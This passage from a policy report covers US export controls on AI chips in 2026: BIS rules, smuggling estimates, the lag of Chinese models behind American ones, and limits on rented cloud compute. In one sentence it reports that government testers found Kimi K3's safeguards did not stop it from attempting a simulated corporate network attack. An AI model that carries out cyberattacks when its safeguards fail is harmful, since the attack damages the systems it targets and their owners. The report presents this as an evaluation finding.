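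The United Arab Emirates has better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a July 2026 rule, lets Emirati government agencies, listed American companies and two local AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The two local companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. BIS cites the country's military ties with the United States, its investment there and its export controls. The November rule keeps this arrangement and sets a presumption of approval for most other Emirati buyers.

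### Foundries and packagers

Controls on finished chips don't help much if a Chinese company can have its own design made abroad. The foundry that makes the chip may not know who is behind the design or what the chip is for. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this by making foundries and packaging companies presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. In April 2026, BIS (2026) listed the three ways they could overcome this presumption. BIS could have approved the designer, the designer could meet the criteria for "authorised" status, or a BIS-approved packager could vouch for the finished chip.

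Since November, a manufacturer's assurance has no longer been enough for many designers. A designer must generally have approved or authorised status itself if it or its ultimate parent is based in one of the five newly controlled countries or a country already under destination controls. This makes a front company in Singapore less useful to a Chinese designer, but genuine Singaporean start-ups have to go through the same process.

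The rule also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or packager ships a controlled data-centre chip for a designer without either status. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so any without existing approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Manufacturers may lose business too. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry and local packagers, which had relied on the packagers' route to handle foreign orders quickly.

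### Checking where a chip is

A licence application records where a chip is supposed to go, but officials have few ways of knowing whether it stays there. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported.

The simplest way to check a chip's location is to time a message to it and back. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most about 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China, where the nearest data centres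 are more than 1,500 kilometres away.

A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved, the network may be busy, or the owner may have disconnected the chip. The system also fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that policies assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. That criticism applies to this method until someone has tested it against owners who are trying to defeat it.

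Location checks could reduce friction for honest buyers, since BIS could approve sales to Malaysia more readily if it could detect chips leaving the country. They would not stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips that stay in Malaysia. They may also deter customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features.

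Congress may still change the export rules this winter. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that in mid-November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### What changing rules cost American partners

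Critics of the American controls complain about changes to the rules as well as the restrictions themselves. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a developer in Singapore faced a cap due to start in May 2025, then no enforcement, then a licence requirement that took effect three days after publication. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He considers uncertainty the bigger problem in the near term, because lenders wait if a borrower cannot tell them when the chips will arrive. Some Malaysian deals were already on hold before the rule appeared, which suggests that the prospect of a change can be enough to delay deals.

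BIS has also changed its reading of older rules. It now maintains that a 2023 control on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent always covered some chips that such companies used remotely, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as discovering a prohibition that had existed for years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS prevails, a company could be penalised even if it followed the rules as they were commonly understood at the time.

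Estimates of the economic damage to whole countries are fairly small. The five newly controlled countries hold about 7% to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to DBS, a Singaporean bank cited in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. An analyst at Macquarie expects a "slowdown, not a halt". In the bank CIMB's worst case for Malaysia, a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so the loss would be small for the country, although the disruption would seriously harm its data-centre industry.

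The losses also fall unevenly. American cloud companies keep their exemption and will probably gain customers from local competitors that have to wait for licences. A Malaysian company can still rent from them, but a government that wanted computing power under its own control gets less of it. Singapore's government has responded by defending the country's reputation, telling reporters that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

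Supporters of frequent changes can point to the H800 and the H20. If BIS had left the 2022 limits alone, Nvidia could have kept selling chips nearly as good as its best to China. But BIS later dropped one system before it had another, and the 18 months between the end of enforcement and the new rule had little to do with keeping up with chip designers. The resulting confusion may have let advanced chips reach Chinese companies while lenders in Malaysia held back. BIS could have avoided much of this harm by keeping the old requirements clearly in force until the replacement was ready.

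## What chip controls have achieved so far

By around the end of 2025, three years after the first American chip controls, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100s' worth of AI computing power, roughly an eighth of the world's total. More than a third of the companies' computing power was in data centres outside China. The figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria counted chips from each source and converted them into H100-equivalents by their speed on 8-bit numbers.

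| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chipmakers' sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation from press reports and indictments |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Production and shipment figures |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data-centre projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
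| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing power Chinese models need for training and serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match supports little more than the order of magnitude. Customs and production data give a similar picture of the chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, compared with 72% in the United States.

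Most of the legally imported computing power arrived after the controls began. Chips bought before October 2022 account for about 63,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents. The rest came from chips designed to stay within the limits, and Nvidia's 1.5 million H20s supplied nearly half of the total.

Chips counted as "Chinese-made" can also contain foreign parts. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic figure. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

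### Smuggling and the criminal cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, nearly 50% more than ChinaTalk's figure. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a secondary source of chips for China at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would have supplied more than legal imports and domestic production combined.

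Epoch AI blended two calculations. One starts with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI assumes that such reports cover about a quarter of the real flow, with a possible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounting for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, it gets a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

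The other calculation is based on dealers in China, where reselling controlled chips is legal and dealers look for customers openly. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. Adding an allowance for chips that bypass dealers gives 700,000 chips.

The dealer method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces and combined this with other reporting. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of under 20,000 to almost 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and added its own for 2025, while Epoch AI borrowed much of the method. Because the three estimates are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

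Two cases account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million of this hardware in China, all in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered went there.

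The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none did. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* nevertheless cites a scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed as background to the tighter American rules of November 2026.

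Smaller cases are sometimes better established. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Journalists have found a student who dealt in six chips and a broker who handled 4,800. Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on detecting individual smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs errors could explain some of it.

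A stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, but it's probably less useful than xAI's. One Chinese dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of connected chips. Nvidia also won't service smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair it. Scattered chips are enough to answer users' questions or run small experiments. If the Supermicro allegations are true, however, some buyers received enough for a large training cluster.

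### What the controls add to the price

Smuggled chips sell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In one deal, servers worth $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, the buyer paid $230 million for an order worth $180 million. Under the delay formula, paying 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price delays a developer by 3 to 5 months.

Few Chinese developers pay that premium on all their computing power. If a company buys a quarter of its computing power at double the normal price and the rest at the normal price, its total bill rises by 25%. That amounts to less than two months, so the controls look weak by this measure.

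But the premium probably reflects the legal alternatives more than the difficulty of smuggling a chip. A company that could legally buy an H20 or rent an H100 in Malaysia had no reason to pay five times the list price for a smuggled one. The price reports also predate the November 2026 limits on renting. If those limits work, smuggled chips should become more expensive. The price also doesn't show how many chips are available. A developer may be able to buy 300 chips at double the price but have no way to get 30,000.

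For training, Huawei's chips are a more expensive substitute than smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, so it is the better buy for training even if smuggling doubles its list price. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a developer that had to switch entirely from B300s to 950DTs would fall about 9 months behind, and Nvidia's better software probably makes the real difference larger. For running finished models, memory speed often matters more, and the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Controls that push Chinese companies towards Huawei therefore hinder training much more than running finished models for customers.

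### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it lagged the frontier by about eight months across a range of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

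When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States in AI. The model beat the leading American models at building web interfaces, the result behind the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into a single index, ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind the American models overall and further behind in pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities.

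Government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

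Two measurements from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a set of reasoning tests, down from 9% in May (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

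American companies released stronger models between those dates, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The gap in scores also doesn't measure how many months behind a model is. If the leaders' scores on a test have hardly moved for a year, a model 3% behind could be many months behind. Comparisons with older American models are easier to interpret, and they have never shown Chinese developers to be level with American ones. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six or seven months, and expects the gap to reach nine months.

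The size of the lead matters to people who want to slow AI development for safety. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* discusses the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Current estimates put that lead at well under a year. Qian doubts that a bigger lead would help, because nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

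### Why the gap doesn't measure the controls

Several things have helped Chinese developers keep up, and without them the chip controls might have left a larger gap. A Chinese model that is seven months behind is therefore not evidence that the controls delayed its developer by seven months.

Chinese developers legally buy or rent many of the chips they use. Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers foreign providers, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. ChinaTalk had doubted that developers could train large models on chips rented abroad, because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but that now looks wrong.

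Chinese chip companies also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's chips and expects the stock to run out in 2026. Until then, Huawei's output partly reflects the rules in place before the restriction.

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This can save a lot of experimentation and computing power. Anthropic says it has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to such campaigns, and blames developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The FBI and two other American agencies made similar accusations in September 2026. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation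 and credits changes to the model's architecture. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models about three or four times the size. If Moonshot's and Z.AI's claims are true, better methods have made up for some of the missing chips.

Other differences would leave Chinese developers behind even if they could buy any chip. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they would buy fewer chips anyway. Qian puts pay at Chinese labs at about an eighth of the American level. The controls probably contribute to both problems, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers and offer its researchers fewer experiments. It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain without the controls.

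### The case that the controls work

The best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese chip production. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's later estimates support the first claim. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

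American and allied controls on manufacturing equipment explain much of this difference. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by connecting more chips, but its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

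Chinese developers' plans also suggest that they are short of chips. According to the person quoted in The Business Times, Moonshot has released a major model about every six months but expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which capacity inside China couldn't replace. If each new model needs the same multiple of the previous one's compute, doubling the interval cuts annual growth in compute from fivefold to about 2.2-fold. After two years, Moonshot would be a year behind its old schedule. This is one anonymous person's account of an internal forecast, and the company has some reason to exaggerate. But a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware says that capacity in Asian data centres has gone idle since the rules changed, which suggests that some Chinese customers have already left.

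### The case that the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Critics say the United States has handed Huawei a protected market. Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum. Developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have a reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. Huawei learns from their complaints what to fix, and each improvement makes the next customer easier to win. Epoch AI calls this a possible, though nascent, "flywheel". Z.AI and DeepSeek already work with Huawei, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

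SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives some support to the idea that supply could follow. If SMIC devoted all its advanced production lines to Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But the dies are useless without memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will make enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will produce use slower memory instead, which suits them to only some tasks.

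Both sides often treat "the controls" as one policy, although the parts affect Huawei in opposite ways. Refusing to sell Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while refusing to sell lithography machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. For now, supply limits Huawei's sales. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, used this point to argue against selling China a more powerful Nvidia chip, the B30A. It said the sales would take little business from Huawei, which already couldn't meet demand.

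The Chinese government also creates demand for domestic chips. IFP notes that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip that the United States was willing to sell, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. Huawei would therefore have had some protected customers even without American controls. Its sales also grew during 2024, when Nvidia was legally selling large numbers of H20s in China.

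In the longer run, the critics may be right that the controls speed up China's chip development. Epoch AI forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand its high-bandwidth memory production twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028, and some of that investment is probably a response to the American ban on memory sales. But even under optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

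### What would settle the argument

The limits on renting compute that took effect in November 2026 will hit some Chinese developers harder than others, so comparing their release dates could help show whether the limits cause delays. According to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If Moonshot's next flagship slips to the middle of 2027, as the person quoted in The Business Times expects, and DeepSeek's arrives on time, a shortage of compute is the likeliest cause. If every developer is late by about the same amount, stricter defences against distillation could explain the delays equally well.

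The type of model that is late should also help to separate the two causes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mostly slow the updates between flagship releases, while limits on renting mostly affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model, in November, but its much larger GLM-5.5 is late, which fits the effect Chan attributes to limits on renting. However, one of the people who described the delay blamed it partly on defences against distillation.

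Huawei should have to make chips largely without its stockpile of foreign memory for the first time in 2027. If it makes far more chips than Epoch AI forecasts, without large-scale smuggling of memory, the argument that controls speed up domestic production will look much stronger. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance leading Western developers get. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

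A successful run wouldn't show whether developers had come to prefer Huawei's chips or couldn't get Nvidia's. The best evidence would be what they buy when both are available. According to Epoch AI, they still choose Nvidia when they can.

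## Customer checks and limits on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one outside China. BIS had long reasoned that a cloud provider sends its customer no chip, software or technology, so renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Cloud companies relied on this reading for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

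The best-known example is INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech was going to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a US server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks of them, worth about $100 million, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, whose customer was INF Tech. The chips never went to China, and as companies commonly understood the rules at the time, nobody in the chain needed a government licence.

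Much bigger companies did the same. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it, he said, was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. ChinaTalk later estimated that renting abroad had given Chinese companies computing power equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, more than they got from any other source.

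### Know-your-customer checks

A government keeps some control over chips when it lets companies rent them out rather than sell them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim built on this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposed that the US government make cloud companies check their customers much as banks do.

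The checks would apply only to customers who rent enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Egan and Heim wanted officials to set the threshold with the industry and revise it as the technology changed, so that ordinary cloud customers stayed below it. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials could then limit a particular customer's computing power instead of refusing chips to a whole country.

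Cloud providers already have much of the information these checks require, because they use it for billing. A provider knows which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run the customer could have done. For example, 5,000 H100s rented for 60 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the total is about 1 × 10^25 FLOP.

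A provider normally can't see what a customer computed. Training tends to keep chips evenly busy for weeks, while the load from serving users rises and falls with the time of day, so power use and network traffic give some clues about which one the customer is doing. But a customer can disguise the pattern, and neither clue reveals whether a model is meant for drug discovery or for weapons. A provider also can't see what the customer rents elsewhere. Someone who needs 5,000 chips for separate experiments could rent 500 from each of ten companies and stay under a threshold at all of them. An agency that received every provider's records could add up the rentals, but only if it could tell that the ten accounts belonged to the same customer.

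In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version of this scheme. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, collecting details such as name, address, means of payment and IP address. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose transaction could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order on AI had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP for such models.

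President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but not for the identity checks, which rested on an order from Trump's first term that he left in place. Members of Congress later proposed a much weaker measure. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

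In the meantime, BIS took a different approach, warning in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List, the American export blacklist. Exporters had to judge for themselves which customers were risky, and BIS told them to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts, as National Law Review notes. Ten megawatts can power several thousand H100s.

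### Section 744.24

The November 2026 rule replaced this warning with a numerical threshold. Its new section 744.24 requires a government licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

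National Law Review worked out how much hardware takes a data centre over the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

INF Tech's 32 racks have a combined TPP of about 83 million, almost seven times the limit.

It is not entirely clear whose chips count towards the 12 million. The text quoted by National Law Review refers to "companies", and WilmerHale takes the limit to cover the combined total that companies from the listed countries receive at a data centre. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", and Katten advises operators to keep a separate count for each customer group. If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, it exceeds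 the limit on WilmerHale's reading, but not if each customer is counted separately.

An operator can't get round the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is only digital. Sites that don't work together count separately, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several independent sites and use them for unrelated experiments or to answer users' questions. It could not combine the chips for one large training run without linking the sites.

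The rule also covers access through intermediaries, because it applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a company from a listed country. According to Holland & Knight, this includes a customer from another country that trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in training one, or provides models to a Chinese company. Read literally, that could affect a European developer that trains a model on rented chips and sells it to just one Chinese client.

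An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but in export law this includes awareness that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, the exporter must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of the customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, exporters could reduce their legal risk by not asking.

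These duties pass to whoever holds the chips. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents a Chinese company more computing power than the limit allows, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in advance (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

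Data centres may supply any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network, if they file a report with BIS. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption should help ByteDance and China's online retailers, which use many chips for recommendations. But it covers only systems that do nothing else, and excludes any that generate text, images or software. A provider that can't see its customers' work will have trouble telling whether a cluster that ranks videos also trains a chatbot.

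The following examples assume that the chips are H100s and that no other Chinese customer uses the same data centre.

| Arrangement | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A German data centre rents 500 chips to a Chinese company | No, because the total is about 7.9 million TPP |
| A Japanese data centre starts renting 1,000 chips it already owns to a Chinese company | Yes, and the operator must apply |
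| A Japanese data centre rents 1,000 chips to an Australian company that trains a model for a Chinese one | Yes |
| A German data centre rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese retailer, only for recommending products | No, if the supplier files the report |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | No, because the section covers only foreign data centres |

The Virginia case is odd for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese developers. National Law Review explains that the section doesn't apply to chips installed in the United States because they have not been exported. The rule makes no exception, however, for data centres that American companies operate abroad.

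Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". For an operator that plans to keep buying American chips, losing access to the next generation could be worse than a fine. Katten points out that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems. The legal text exempts them, but under the introduction, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

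### How large a model the limit allows

A Chinese company that stays within the limit can train a useful model but not a frontier one. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, which together perform up to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3 × 10^17 a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A run of that size would take about two years on 750 chips, and one that reached Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

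Training a model as good as GPT-4 would now take much less time, because algorithms have improved since OpenAI trained it in 2022. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, four years of progress cut it by a factor of about 80, and 750 H100s could train such a model in about ten days. At Gundlach's slower rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would take four months. Neither figure includes the many smaller runs usually needed first to find the right methods.

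Current models need far more computing power than the limit allows. Mistral's 3,800 chips for Large 4 are five times the limit, even if each counts as only one H100. Because the limit is fixed, a company that depends on renting within it should fall further behind each year, like the capped developer described earlier. It can avoid this by getting a licence or using other chips. The limit affects Chinese developers less if they train mainly in China.

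The 12 million figure therefore suits the aim of holding back Chinese frontier developers. It is a poor way to prevent misuse, because a group that wanted a specialised model for cyberattacks might need less computing power than the rule allows. The limit also doesn't apply to an American, European or Malaysian customer with no connection to the listed countries, whatever it intends to train. Egan and Heim's proposal would have covered such customers if they rented enough computing power.

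### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A Japanese company that rents a chip in Osaka to a customer in Beijing doesn't ship anything. BIS seemed to accept this limit when it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, but it issued the rule before the bill had passed. In its announcement, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

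The rule's structure gives BIS a partial answer, because section 744.24 formally regulates the supply of hardware and treats renting as one of the uses that can make a licence necessary. Export law has long restricted goods according to what the recipient will do with them, so BIS probably has the authority to stop Nvidia from shipping new chips to a data centre with large Chinese customers. Its legal case is weaker for chips that are already installed, when only the customer changes. WilmerHale also notes that the rule requires existing data centres to obtain a licence within 90 days without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift.

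The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may license and penalise. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the Senate had not passed it as of a Mint report on 17 November.

Congress may reach a similar result through the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the bill. The act includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, backs those provisions. The defence bill had not passed at the time, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

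New powers would probably not settle the dispute over whether past remote use needed a licence. BIS now says its 2023 control already covered remote use if a Chinese company took more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, the INF Tech deal may have needed a licence if the company was the main user in Jakarta.

### Nvidia's own limit

Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to a November CNBC report cited by Mint. It also warned them that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both sides to legal action. The 50% threshold matches BIS's reading of the 2023 control, so Nvidia may have adopted it to protect itself.

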